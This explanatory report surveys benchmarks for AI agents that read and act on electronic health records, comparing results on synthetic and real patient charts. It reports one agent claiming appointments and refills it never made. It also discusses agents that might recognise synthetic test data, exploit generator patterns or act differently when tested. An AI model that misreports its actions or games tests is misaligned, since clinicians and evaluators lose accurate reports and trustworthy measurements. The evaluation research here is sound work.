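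A partial explanation of the rules can cause more errors. In another test, the researchers gave agents short, true notes about how to read a status. One note explained which laboratory results count as usable but didn't mention that a result also needs a value. With this note, Luna wrongly called 15 of 32 claims "supported" when the chart didn't contain enough evidence, compared with 3 of 32 with an irrelevant note of the same length. Across all four notes and both models, relevant advice still raised strict success by 6.8 points on average, so hospitals should check which errors their instructions add as well as which they remove.

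### Which models the hint helped

Cuturrufo and colleagues repeated the experiment on new patients, and then tried models from other companies:

| Model | Synthetic patients | Without the hint | With the hint | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, main study | 225 | 40.7% | 51.3% | +10.6 (8.4 to 12.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, replication | 48 | 37.8% | 48.9% | +11.1 (6.8 to 15.4) |
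| GPT-5.6 Terra, replication | 48 | 35.9% | 80.4% | +44.5 (41.2 to 47.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24 | 8.9% | 10.3% | +1.4 (−1.3 to 4.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 64.1% | 65.6% | +1.6 (−2.3 to 5.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48 | 18.2% | 14.6% | −3.7 (−9.4 to 2.1) |

The replication reproduced both effects. Strict success rose for Luna and Terra, and their correct "insufficient evidence" labels fell by 13 to 30 points. Accidentally correct labels also recurred. When these two models failed to find the visit and the correct answer was "insufficient evidence", they gave that label in 298 of 316 cases.

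The other three models showed no clear benefit. Qwen already found the visit in 99.5% of its tasks without the hint, so the hint could barely improve that, and Qwen's low score must have other causes. The models had different patients and settings, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it does show that a result about instructions for one model may not apply to another.

Questions were harder when they required following a longer chain of records, such as from a visit through a procedure to a laboratory result or diagnosis. Luna's strict success on these questions was at most 13%, even with the hint.

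HL7's validator found no errors in the charts, but its terminology checks were off, so it could have missed nonexistent or misplaced codes that made some tasks harder than intended. Such errors wouldn't explain the effect of the hint, since the agent searched the same chart in both conditions.

A fault that spoils the comparison between charts is a bigger threat to this kind of test. For example, if the question is worded slightly differently for Ruth's "supported" and "refuted" charts, an agent's answer might change because of the wording rather than the chart. Cuturrufo and colleagues planted mismatches like this in 192 sets of charts. Checks on each task by itself missed all of them, while checks that compared the charts within a set caught all 192.

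### When searching helps, and when it hurts

PatientFlowSynth tests whether agents can find and interpret particular records. Park and colleagues asked broader questions about the patients in Synthetic Hospital, whose charts they had assembled from medical exam questions. They first tested ten models without agents, giving each model the relevant parts of a chart in one prompt.

The best model at listing a patient's diagnoses had an F1 score of 0.73, with the reference diagnoses weighted by severity. The best score for summaries was 0.55. Models almost never invented findings in their summaries, but they left out between 45% and 62% of the important findings.

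Kimi 2.5, which had also written much of the charts' text, had the top diagnosis score. To see whether Kimi benefited from reading its own style, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.3 rewrite the charts of 100 patients. Kimi's diagnosis score rose slightly, by 0.025, so style probably wasn't helping it. But the reference answers, which came from Kimi's reading of the exam questions, stayed the same. Kimi could still have an advantage if it tends to read a case the same way twice.

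The researchers then tested three models as agents on 100 patients. In one condition, the agent received the same text as before but worked over several turns and could use tools. In another, it received only a patient identifier and had to search the record, with 13 tools and up to 40 actions. Each cell below gives the scores for the single prompt, the agent given the text, and the agent that searched the record.

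| Task | GPT-5.3 | Mistral Large | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the diagnoses | 0.71 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.55 / 0.79 / 0.89 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.12 / 0.09 |
| Find the relevant sections | 0.83 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Work out why a doctor ordered a scan | 0.52 / 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.16 / 0.20 |

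Outside diagnosis, agents that searched the chart themselves never clearly beat the single prompt, and they often did much worse. Much of the loss appeared even when the agent had the text from the start, so failed searches can't explain that part. Some sessions ended without a usable answer and scored zero. They used 145,000 input tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for successful sessions. A hospital that can collect the right part of the chart with a fixed program might get better results by sending it to a model in one prompt. However, the comparison covers only three models and one agent design, and a better design might reduce the loss.

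On diagnosis, by contrast, all three models scored higher as agents than with a single prompt. Park and colleagues explain that the evidence is spread over several visits, and that an agent can navigate the record better than a model can absorb it in one prompt. That may be partly right, but it doesn't easily explain the results for Llama 4 Scout, which had the lowest diagnosis score of the three with a single prompt and the highest as an agent. As a self-searching agent, it came last on every other task.

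### Answers in the later notes

The way Park and colleagues built the charts suggests another explanation. Their program adds the correct earlier diagnoses to later notes, in a problem list under the past medical history. The reference answer for the diagnosis task consists of those same diagnoses plus the one from the last visit. The researchers hid each note's assessment and plan from the agents so that the answer wouldn't leak, but they don't describe hiding the past medical history.

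Patient 1973 is the man with a perforated appendix, a blood sugar crisis and respiratory failure. By these rules, the note for his last visit lists the appendicitis and the blood sugar crisis, so an agent could copy both diagnoses without considering any symptoms. It would miss the respiratory failure, which carries the most weight, but both diagnoses it listed would be correct. The scoring formula would give it 0.73, the same score as the best of the ten models with a single prompt.

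In the full dataset, 4,334 of the 5,602 visits (77%) have a later visit whose note should name the diagnosis. Because of the list, the diagnosis test could largely measure whether an agent can find the latest note. That would favor a weak model with good search tools, and it would explain why searching helped with diagnosis but not with summaries, which have no ready-made list to copy.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Models given the text in a single prompt presumably had the same lists, but they scored lower. Llama's score also rose from 0.55 to 0.79 when it ran as an agent with the text supplied, before it searched for anything. Perhaps it needed several turns to identify or use the lists, or its single-prompt answers had an unrelated problem. Park and colleagues didn't test any of this, but they could by deleting the carried-forward diagnoses and rerunning the agents,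 or by scoring only the diagnosis from the last visit.

Doctors also read problem lists, so an agent that uses one isn't cheating. But the earlier diagnoses on the synthetic lists are always right, because the program copied them from the answer key. An agent that learned to trust them completely would be misled by a hospital list on which someone had left a pneumonia marked "active" for four years.

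### Orders, conversations and long histories

Other tests on constructed data cover skills that these two mostly leave out. In *FHIR-AgentEval*, Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to manage appointments and genetic tests. The 43 tasks run on a FHIR server that resets between tasks, and a program checks both the agent's reply and the data left on the server.

Mokssit and colleagues compared five versions of an agent, some with access to the FHIR specification and some with a memory of earlier tasks. Memory helped in all four experimental settings, mainly because agents with it less often chose the wrong tool or confused two types of resource. On tasks the agents hadn't practised, the best version with memory improved success by 9.1%. There were only 43 tasks in all, so this is a difference of at most about four tasks per run.

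In a busy clinic, deciding whether to book an appointment may be harder for an agent than booking it. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that talk to patients. A language model at Amazon's health AI group wrote 1,200 patient scenarios, and another played the patient in conversations of up to 15 turns. The agent could see the patient's medications and other details but had to ask what was wrong. It had 15 tools for tasks such as booking visits and requesting refills.

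All ten models handled the patient's request acceptably in at least 93% of conversations. Triage (working out how urgently someone needs care) was much harder, with pass rates ranging from 32% to 88%. Agents often booked what the patient asked for without first asking about symptoms. The weakest agent also reported appointments and refills that it had never called a tool to make.

The best overall score was 4.25 out of 5. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded the conversations and also took the top two places. The grading was blind to which model was being graded, but a model may still give higher scores to writing like its own. In a check on 75 conversations, their scores were within one point of the clinicians' average in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the skill, but one point is a large difference on a five-point scale. The graders also gave a 4 by default when a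 conversation offered little chance to show a skill, so a score slightly above 4 could come from many routine conversations and a few excellent ones.

*ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about why a patient's health changed, which real records seldom answer. Its synthetic records, which aren't in FHIR, cover 100 people. Each person has one to five years of daily readings from wearable devices, occasional medical examinations, and a log of events such as a new exercise routine. For each event, the generator sets how much the event changes a measurement such as resting heart rate, how quickly the effect builds up, and how it fades. A program can therefore calculate which event contributed most to a fall in heart rate and use that as the correct answer.

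The benchmark has 10,000 questions. Language models with search tools answered 45% to 63% of them correctly, and agents that queried a database scored 48% to 58%. Systems that retrieved passages from a store of memories scored at most 38%. No method got more than 31% of the "why" questions right. The "why" questions required the agent to separate many overlapping effects, because about nine events, counting long-term habits, were affecting a person on an average day.

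Li and colleagues regard passing the benchmark as necessary, because a method that fails on such clean data is unlikely to succeed on a real record. This is reasonable for finding a value or comparing two months, but less convincing for the "why" questions, because no formula connects events and measurements in a real patient's chart. An agent could fail to reproduce the generator's ranking of nine events and still give a doctor a useful explanation.

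### Patients who never change

In most of these tests, nothing happens to the patient while the agent works. Suppose Ruth's agent finds that her last HbA1c is fourteen months old and orders a new one. The server stores the order, but no laboratory receives it and no result comes back. The tester can confirm the order but can't find out whether the agent would have read the result and suggested a change to her metformin.

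In these tests, an untreated patient doesn't get worse, so a slow agent loses nothing by waiting. An agent that orders every available scan doesn't keep anyone else from using the scanner. If the agent prescribes the wrong drug, no harm appears in the chart, so the grader has to recognise the mistake from the order alone.

Adding a simulated conversation or a changing appointment book to a test doesn't show how treatment would affect a patient. In PatientAgentBench, a booked slot becomes unavailable and a refill reduces the number remaining, but these are changes to the clinic's records rather than the patient's body. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which describes training agents in simulated consultations, acknowledges that its simulator doesn't model how a prescribed treatment affects the patient. Instead, an automatic grader compares the agent's treatment plan with information about the case.

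*ClinEnv* (2026) replays real hospital admissions as a sequence of decisions. At each stage, the model must question simulated sources, such as a nurse and a laboratory, before it commits to a decision. The grader then compares the model's decisions with what happened according to the record. It may count a reasonable alternative to the doctors' choice as a mistake, since nobody knows how the patient would have fared with it.

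Testers stop the Synthea simulation and export the charts before the agent starts, so the patients don't change during the test. Even if the simulation kept running, most of Synthea's drugs would have no effect on the patients.

### A hospital that responds

In March 2026, Luo, Kim and colleagues proposed a fuller alternative in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Their simulator would connect a "hospital engine", which tracks beds, staff and equipment, to a "patient engine", which simulates the disease and its response to treatment. A patient could then deteriorate because a test was late, and extensive scans for one patient could leave too little capacity for another. They also suggested testing agents with simultaneous emergencies and equipment failures.

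A version of this simulator is now running. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, used it to put agents in charge of an emergency department for a whole shift. Each shift had twelve patients, who arrived at different times. Test results came back after a delay, vital signs changed, and patients had hidden thresholds at which they would get worse. The researchers ran each agent on ten shifts, and a language model, GPT-4.1, graded the care of every patient from 1 to 5:

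| Agent | Diagnosis | Critical actions | Timeliness | Where the patient went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.47 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 2.93 |
| Codex | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 4.03 |
| Claude Code | 4.22 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 4.53 |
| Claude Code with clinical tools and a manual | 4.39 | 2.94 | 3.34 | 4.52 |
| Asclepius | 4.38 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 4.54 |

Every agent scored much lower on critical actions and timeliness than on diagnosis. Agents often identified the disease but then ordered only part of the treatment, or none of it. They also followed their instructions less closely as the shift went on, and the most severely ill patients tended to wait too long. A test with one unchanging patient could have caught an incomplete prescription, but it could not have shown an agent neglecting a patient because eleven others needed attention.

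Asclepius, the researchers' own system, starts from Claude Code with the tools and manual. It adds a library of treatments, uses separate helpers for triage, diagnosis and completing treatment, and rewrites the manual between shifts. Six of the ten shifts had guided those rewrites, so the scores on the other four are better evidence. On those four, the gain was 0.63 points in critical actions, which was statistically significant, and 0.31 points in timeliness, which was not. The pattern was the same when four other language models regraded the patients, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4.1.

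When simulated patients change over time, the simulator's designers must decide how quickly they get worse without treatment. Real charts are a poor guide because doctors treat most seriously ill patients. If the simulator makes sepsis progress too slowly, an agent that is slow to treat it will look safe. Yuan and colleagues' grader compares each patient's care with a reference course instead of counting how many simulated patients recover, so an agent that helped a patient in an unexpected way could still lose points.

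## Do the results carry over to real records?

An agent that does well on synthetic records is useful to a hospital only if it also does well on the hospital's real ones. Results transfer when those on synthetic records agree with those on real records. Agents' scores, their ranking and the kinds of error they make can each transfer without the others.

### Scores, rankings and errors

Suppose a hospital tests five agents on 100 tasks with synthetic records and 100 tasks with its own:

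| Agent | Synthetic records | Real records | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| B | 85% | 62% | 23 |
| C | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| D | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| E | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Mean | 77% | 49.4% | 27.6 |

The scores don't transfer. Agent A fails one task in ten on synthetic records and four in ten on real ones.

The ranking transfers almost perfectly, since only A and B change places. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n agents, and d for the number of places each agent moves, the formula is

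ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A and B each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A hospital that used the synthetic test only to choose an agent would pick A and score two points lower than with B, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 100 tasks. But with only five agents, a random ranking would match the synthetic one at least this closely in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time.

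The drops are also fairly similar across agents, so this hospital could estimate a sixth agent's score on real records by subtracting about 28 points from its score on synthetic ones. Another hospital would have to measure its own drop first.

A model may make different kinds of errors on real records even when the rankings carry over. Suppose A fails ten tasks on synthetic records, eight because it misreads status fields and two because it makes arithmetic mistakes. On real records it makes the same ten errors, and it fails 30 more tasks because it searches with LOINC codes that the hospital doesn't use. A developer with only the synthetic results would work on status fields, which could raise A's score on real records by at most eight points.

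### The missing experiment

To measure transfer properly, researchers would run the same agents on synthetic and real records at several hospitals, using the same task templates and scoring. A task template is an instruction with blanks for details such as the patient and the test, so "find the last HbA1c result and order a new test if it is more than a year old" works with either kind of chart. The comparison needs several hospitals because a single hospital's local codes or habits could cause the whole drop in scores between synthetic and real records.

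The charts would also need to be similar in length, because otherwise the drop might only mean that long charts are harder. If an agent can tell that a chart is synthetic and behaves differently because of it, the results will differ for a reason unrelated to its skill with records.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of agents. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that meet some of these conditions.

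### Language models on two sets of tables

*EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested the same 20 language models on questions about synthetic and real patients. The synthetic records came from Synthea, and the real ones came from eICU, a database of intensive care records from several institutions. Each source supplied 100 questions for each of eleven types of task. For each question, the models received a small table in the prompt and answered in one turn, without tools or FHIR, so they weren't working as agents.

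Seven of the task types, such as counting readings or adding two amounts, need only the table. The averages below are calculated from the published scores of the Google and OpenAI models on those seven tasks.

| Model | Synthea | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 27.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.0% | 15.6% |

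The models rank the same on synthetic and real records, though some scores are higher on real records and others are lower. But these are old models with very different abilities, and almost any test would put them in roughly this order. Choosing between two current models with similar scores is harder. The ranking also changed on individual tasks. When averaging a patient's readings, Gemini 2.5 ranked first of the five models on Synthea, with 82%, but fourth on eICU, with 47%.

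Yang and colleagues describe the patterns on the two datasets as highly consistent, but some of that consistency probably comes from a reporting error. Each of four Qwen models has the same published score on both datasets for every task, although the questions were different, and two DeepSeek models have nearly the same scores on both. A rank correlation across all 20 models would therefore be misleading.

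The questions also differed in ways unrelated to realism. In the printed subtraction example, the Synthea version uses an income of 179,235.89 and healthcare expenses of 145,000.35, while the eICU version uses body weights such as 70.5 and 68.4. Gemini 1.5 scored 19% on the Synthea version of the task and 74% on the eICU one. For addition, the Synthea example names the patient and both amounts. In the eICU example, the question is what "this patient" was charged, but the table below it lists several patients and has separate columns for cost and tax. GPT-4.1 scored 84% on the Synthea version of this task and 11% on the eICU one, and unclear wording could explain much of the difference.

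A ranking of methods on synthetic records can't carry over to real ones if the test is so easy that every method does well. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares four methods for predicting lung cancer and stroke, from logistic regression to recent models built for tables. All four scored almost perfectly on Synthea patients. The paper attributes this to the rules that generate the patients, and treats the result as a sanity check instead of evidence about real patients.

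### PatientFlowSynth on Boston charts

Cuturrufo and colleagues came closer to testing agents on both synthetic and real records. After their main test on Synthea patients, they took 74 patients from the public sample of MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, and wrote questions about laboratory tests and procedures. They edited each chart into four versions, as they had in the main test.

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra answered every question twice under each of two sets of instructions. Both sets listed the searches and citations the scoring required, but only one gave the full rules for how a record's status affects the label.

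| Measure | Luna, without and with the rules | Terra, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 592 | 371 / 576 | 370 / 587 |
| Right labels when evidence was insufficient, of 148 | 1 / 148 | 0 / 148 |
| Strict success | 62.7% / 97.1% | 62.5% / 99.2% |

Without the rules, charts with insufficient evidence accounted for about two thirds of the wrong answers. Luna had a similar weakness on Synthea charts, where it recognised missing evidence only about 30% of the time when it had found the right visit. The remedy looks similar too, since both models labelled every Synthea claim correctly when they had the full rules and complete search results. This is some evidence that one kind of error and its remedy carry over to real records.

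The researchers nevertheless say that the Boston test measures how well agents follow supplied rules on edited charts, and that it doesn't show transfer between institutions. Their caution is justified because all the patients came from one hospital and one team had converted their records to FHIR. The pooled gain of 35.6 points has a narrow 95% interval (33.0 to 38.1), but that interval accounts only for the choice of patients, not for differences in codes or FHIR conversion between hospitals.

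The editing also made the real charts more like the synthetic ones, because the researchers controlled the records that decided each answer. The agents no longer had to find a visit first, which had caused much of the trouble on Synthea. Because the tasks differed, Luna's scores of 51% on Synthea and 97% in Boston don't show that real charts are easier than synthetic ones.

Oracle's care-gap benchmark offers another hint about errors, because the main kind was the same for real and synthetic patients. Bazgir and colleagues scored explanations of care gaps for both. On the real records, 61% of 123 explanations passed the check on dates, and at least 97% passed each of the other checks. In the original synthetic version, 17 of 23 explanations (74%) passed the check on dates, and every failed explanation had a date error. The two evaluations used different set-ups, and 23 explanations are too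 few to compare the scores precisely.

### Three benchmarks built on real patients

MedAgentBench, by Jiang and colleagues, has 300 tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates, using the charts of 100 Stanford patients. Most of the tasks are short, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. *ART* (2026) used the same testing framework to compare three kinds of task, with 200 of each:

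| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve a value | 100% | 100% |
| Combine values from a 24-hour period | 28% | 64% |
| Apply a threshold or condition | 32% | 38% |

Newer models have long since replaced both models, but the results show how much an overall score depends on the mix of tasks. Both would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up only of lookups. The grader compared only the final value with the reference, so an agent that used the wrong time period but happened to get the right number would have passed.

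FHIR-AgentBench, by Lee and colleagues, has 2,931 questions about the 100 patients in the MIMIC-IV sample. The questions come from an earlier collection that more than 200 healthcare workers contributed to. The researchers restored the original dates and spellings, then ran database queries to get the reference answers. An average chart has about 9,000 resources, or about 3 million tokens as JSON.

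The best agent in 2025 used OpenAI's o4-mini, worked over several turns and wrote Python code to process what it retrieved. It answered 50% of the questions correctly. Without code, the same model scored 20%. Four models using the best design scored between 44% and 50%, so the design mattered more than the choice of model.

Agents made many of their errors by looking in the wrong place. For one question, the agent had to count how many times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output, which is waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening. It retrieved 98 Procedure resources, found no match and answered zero, but the hospital had stored 68 such measurements as Observations. Agents also searched for standard codes where the hospital used its own, and failed to follow references from medication orders to the drugs ordered.

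In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) raised the score to 77% on 424 of the questions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding answers that another language model judged correct. The trained agent had up to six turns and two tools, one for retrieving records and one for running Python.

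Part of that gain may be specific to the Boston data. Knorr and colleagues explain that training lets the agent learn the structure and conventions of the server it works with, and that two hospitals can store the same fact in different resources, fields or codes. An agent that has learned where this hospital keeps ostomy output would have an advantage on these questions, but it might look in the wrong place at another hospital. Their server held only these 100 patients, so the result can't show how the agent would do at a second hospital.

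PhysicianBench, by Liu and colleagues, has far fewer tasks, but they are much longer. Its 100 tasks come from cases in which a Stanford primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to read the chart, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it.

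In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best result among 12 models, completing 46% of tasks on average over three runs, but it completed only 28% of the tasks in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. These scores predate the latest models.

| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
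| Finding data | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Placing orders and other actions | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Writing documents | 18.4% | 28.1% |

Most reasoning failures were omissions. When the researchers compared GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in detail, both models usually reached a sensible conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The most common failure in placing orders was to describe the right order in the note but never create it.

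These percentages are shares of all failures, so they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains and don't show that reasoning is the step an agent is most likely to get wrong. They also differ greatly from the results of FHIR-AgentBench, where agents often failed to find the data or to read its structure. Both benchmarks use real patients, but agents have to provide facts in FHIR-AgentBench and a treatment plan in this one.

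### Why comparing benchmarks doesn't isolate realism

The table gives the best results from four synthetic and real benchmarks. Comparing their scores may not give a reliable estimate of the effect of realism.

| Benchmark | Records | Task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientFlowSynth, main test and replication | Synthea | Label one or two claims | Every label, citation and required search is right | 80% (GPT-5.6 Terra, with the hint) |
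| ESL-Bench | Synthetic, with wearable data | Answer a question | The answer is right | 63% (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) |
| FHIR-AgentBench | Boston | Answer a question | The answer is right | 77% (trained Qwen3-8B) |
| PhysicianBench | Stanford, altered | Manage a case | Every checkpoint passes | 46% (GPT-5.5) |

The benchmarks have only their broad subject in common. The best result on each came from a different model, and grading alone can produce a large gap in scores. PhysicianBench has an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task. If an agent had an 89% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would complete about 46% of the tasks (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). The same work could therefore score 89% or 46%, depending on whether the grader counts checkpoints or whole tasks.

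Even two benchmarks on real records can rank the same models differently. Qiao and colleagues tested agents on the Boston database without FHIR, and three of their models also appear in PhysicianBench:

| Model | Qiao and colleagues, answerable questions | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 23.0% |

Gemini ranks last on PhysicianBench and first on the other real-record test. If a synthetic benchmark also ranked Gemini first, its ranking would seem to transfer well to the other test but not to PhysicianBench. Researchers need to know how much rankings vary between real-record tests before they can attribute a change in ranking to synthetic data.

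A better approach is to keep the benchmark the same and change only the records. *AgentEHR* (2026) does part of this with real data, dividing MIMIC-IV cases into common and rare conditions and also using the older MIMIC-III database. Adding synthetic patients with the same tasks would bring it close to the missing experiment, though still for a single hospital.

Researchers could also test one difference at a time. They could replace the LOINC codes in the Synthea charts with the Boston hospital's own codes, translate the codes in the Boston charts into LOINC, and give the same agents the original and recoded versions of both sets. If scores were lower with local codes in both the real and synthetic charts, the codes would be the cause. Any remaining difference between the real and synthetic charts would have to come from something else, such as their length or contradictions.

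### Does failure on clean data predict failure on real data?

Li and colleagues make a more limited claim for ESL-Bench. They think a system must pass it to succeed on real records, since noisier data should be harder, but that passing does not guarantee success. They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check a small part of a program by itself.

The argument is strongest when the real task includes the synthetic one. If an agent can't pick out the latest of three HbA1c results in Ruth Calder's chart, it will probably struggle with thirty results from two laboratories. But the argument doesn't hold when the test, rather than the agent, caused the failure, as sometimes happens.

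A faulty generator can make a good agent fail. If it gives ordinary appendicitis the code for a ruptured appendix, as in Synthea's documentation, a correct search for ordinary appendicitis finds nothing and the tester marks the agent wrong. The same search would work in a hospital that had coded the patient correctly.

Scoring rules can have the same effect, as Cuturrufo and colleagues found. When Terra had the full rules and complete search results for synthetic patients, it got all 384 labels right, but its citations matched the accepted set only 56 times, for a strict success rate of 15%. In the other 328 cases, it left out the record of the visit. Terra's strict success rate was 99% on the edited Boston charts, where the scoring didn't require that record, so a hospital that had rejected Terra for its score on the clean synthetic data would have made a mistake.

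A clean chart can also be harder for an agent than a messy one. Suppose Ruth's synthetic chart mentions diabetes only in a single Condition resource, and the agent fails to search for Conditions. It then has no other direct statement of the diagnosis. In a hospital, years of copied notes can mislead an agent about dates, but they would probably repeat the diagnosis many times, so an agent that never searched for Conditions might still find it.

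Training may also make Synthea scores less predictive of performance on real records. An agent that has learned the Boston hospital's conventions, like the one Knorr and colleagues trained, might search a Synthea server for local codes that aren't there. It could then score poorly on Synthea and still perform well in Boston.

A failure on synthetic records is a useful warning only once someone has read the transcript and found that the agent was at fault. If 20 of 100 tasks fail and 8 of those failures come from wrong codes or overly strict scoring, the other 12 are reasons for concern. Success on synthetic records is weaker evidence of how the agent would do in a hospital, but it does show that the agent can write a valid search and follow a reference, which some agents cannot do.

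### Where real records fall short

The real-record benchmarks cover very few hospitals. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench use records from Stanford patients, while FHIR-AgentBench and AgentEHR use records from patients at one Boston hospital. Several studies use records from the same 100 patients. Lee and colleagues wrote questions about these patients, Knorr and colleagues trained an agent on their records, and Cuturrufo and colleagues edited 74 of their charts.

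*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) draws on the same sample. It tests MedGuard, a safeguard for agents whose tools develop faults, on 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions about 45 patients. Each model attempted every question under five faults, for 500 attempts per model. Qwen3.5 answered 130 correctly with MedGuard and 89 without it, while GPT-OSS answered 187 correctly with it and 133 without. The other two models showed no clear gain, and MedGuard didn't clearly beat a version with only extra instructions on any of the four. The paper warns that these patients aren't an independent hospital cohort. Studies that share patients can agree with each other even if their results don't hold at another hospital.

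Privacy restricts access to more varied data. Lee and colleagues used the small public sample partly because it works with commercial models as well as open ones. Liu and colleagues released PhysicianBench openly, but only with altered records. They also translated the records into standard codes such as LOINC, so their agents never encountered the local codes that caused failures in Boston. An agent that does well on these real patients' records could still fail at a hospital that hasn't translated its codes in the same way.

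Real charts are also incomplete as ground truth. Suppose Ruth is a real patient, and another clinic measured her HbA1c last month but never sent the result. Her hospital's latest result is still the 7.9% from September 2022. A database query would return that result, and the grader would approve an agent that ordered a new test based on her chart, although Ruth doesn't need one. Similarly, for the 24% of FHIR-AgentBench questions where the query found nothing, the event may never have happened, or nobody may have recorded it.

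Questions about causes are harder still. Li and colleagues point out that real records often give no definite answer to why a measurement changed, because treatments overlap and context is missing. Clinicians can review the reference answers, but at the pace of the PhysicianBench reviews, with two rounds of about 20 minutes each per task, 100 tasks would take about 67 hours. A study at several hospitals would have to repeat the work at each one.

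## Can an agent recognise or exploit synthetic records?

An agent may treat synthetic records differently from real ones, which would undermine comparisons between its results on the two. It could do well on synthetic charts because it has learned patterns left by the program that generated them, because the test was in its training data, or because it suspects it is being tested and works more carefully than it would on a ward. Any of these can happen even when each chart looks plausible to a doctor.

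### One Synthea patient

A sample Synthea file describes a boy named Donnell534 Ted955 Koss676, whose doctor is Ester635 Baca589. Synthea adds these digits by default so that the names look obviously fake. A setting in its standard configuration file, `generate.append_numbers_to_person_names`, controls this. The project's guide to frequently used settings, *Common Configuration*, doesn't list it, so some testers may not know that they can turn the digits off.

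Other fields in the boy's Patient resource also give him away:

| Field | Value | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Generated by Synthea", with a version and two seeds | Names the program |
| Identifier | The web address of Synthea's code | Names the program again |
| Social Security number | 999-77-6266 | Real ones never start with 9 |
| Phone | 555-823-5005 | 555 isn't a working area code |
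| Postal code | 00000 | No American town has this code |

A short script can replace all of these, but the clinical data would take more work. At a visit dated the day he was born, the boy has a blood pressure of 125/84, a heart rate of 69 and a breathing rate of 13. Those are normal for an adult, but a newborn's heart usually beats more than 100 times a minute.

The values in his blood count are also inconsistent. The concentration of haemoglobin inside the red cells should equal the haemoglobin level divided by the fraction of the blood made up of red cells. That gives 12.328 / 0.47057, or 26.2 g/dL, but the record has 35.2. A FHIR validator wouldn't flag this, but a model that checked the arithmetic could. The population seed looks like a timestamp from September 2023, so newer versions of Synthea may produce more consistent records.

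Some signs that records are synthetic appear only when you compare charts. Synthea limits history to ten years by default, so the resolved illnesses in a population from one run all fall after the same date. The small vocabulary of codes is another sign.

In Synthetic Hospital, Park and colleagues put the sections of every note in a fixed order under standard headers. They also count each patient's dates from a fixed start date. Patient 1973's first visit is on 15 January 2020, and the other 1,267 patients may well share that date. An agent with access to one chart can't see this pattern, but a model trained on hundreds of charts could learn it.

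Recognising a synthetic chart raises an agent's score only if the pattern it recognises is connected to the right answer. In Synthetic Hospital, patients average 4.4 visits and 3.6 reference diagnoses. An agent that learned to list about one diagnosis per visit would make fewer wrong guesses, but a real patient's problem list isn't limited by the number of visits. In PatientFlowSynth, "conflicting evidence" is the right label for a quarter of the main claims, presumably far more often than in a clinic.

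ESL-Bench, the test with wearable data, may be easier to exploit. Li and colleagues make each event's effect on a measurement build up along an S-shaped curve and then fade exponentially. A developer could write a tool that fits those curves to the data and ranks the events. This might raise the agent's score on "why" questions a lot without benefiting real patients. None of the three studies reports an agent exploiting its test in these ways.

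### Rewriting the notes with a second model

A model may also have an advantage on text that it wrote itself. Park and colleagues tested whether Kimi 2.5 benefited from its own style by having GPT-5.3 rewrite 100 patients' charts that Kimi had written. The diagnoses, findings, laboratory values and order of events stayed the same. Four models did the same tasks on both versions. The table gives the change in score when GPT-5.3's text replaced Kimi's.

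| Model | Diagnosis | Summary | Finding relevant sections | Reason for a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +0.025 | −0.004 | −0.074 | −0.032 |
| GPT-5.3 | −0.010 | −0.003 | −0.144 | −0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.003 | +0.003 | −0.087 | −0.020 |
| GLM 5 | −0.021 | +0.027 | −0.058 | −0.041 |
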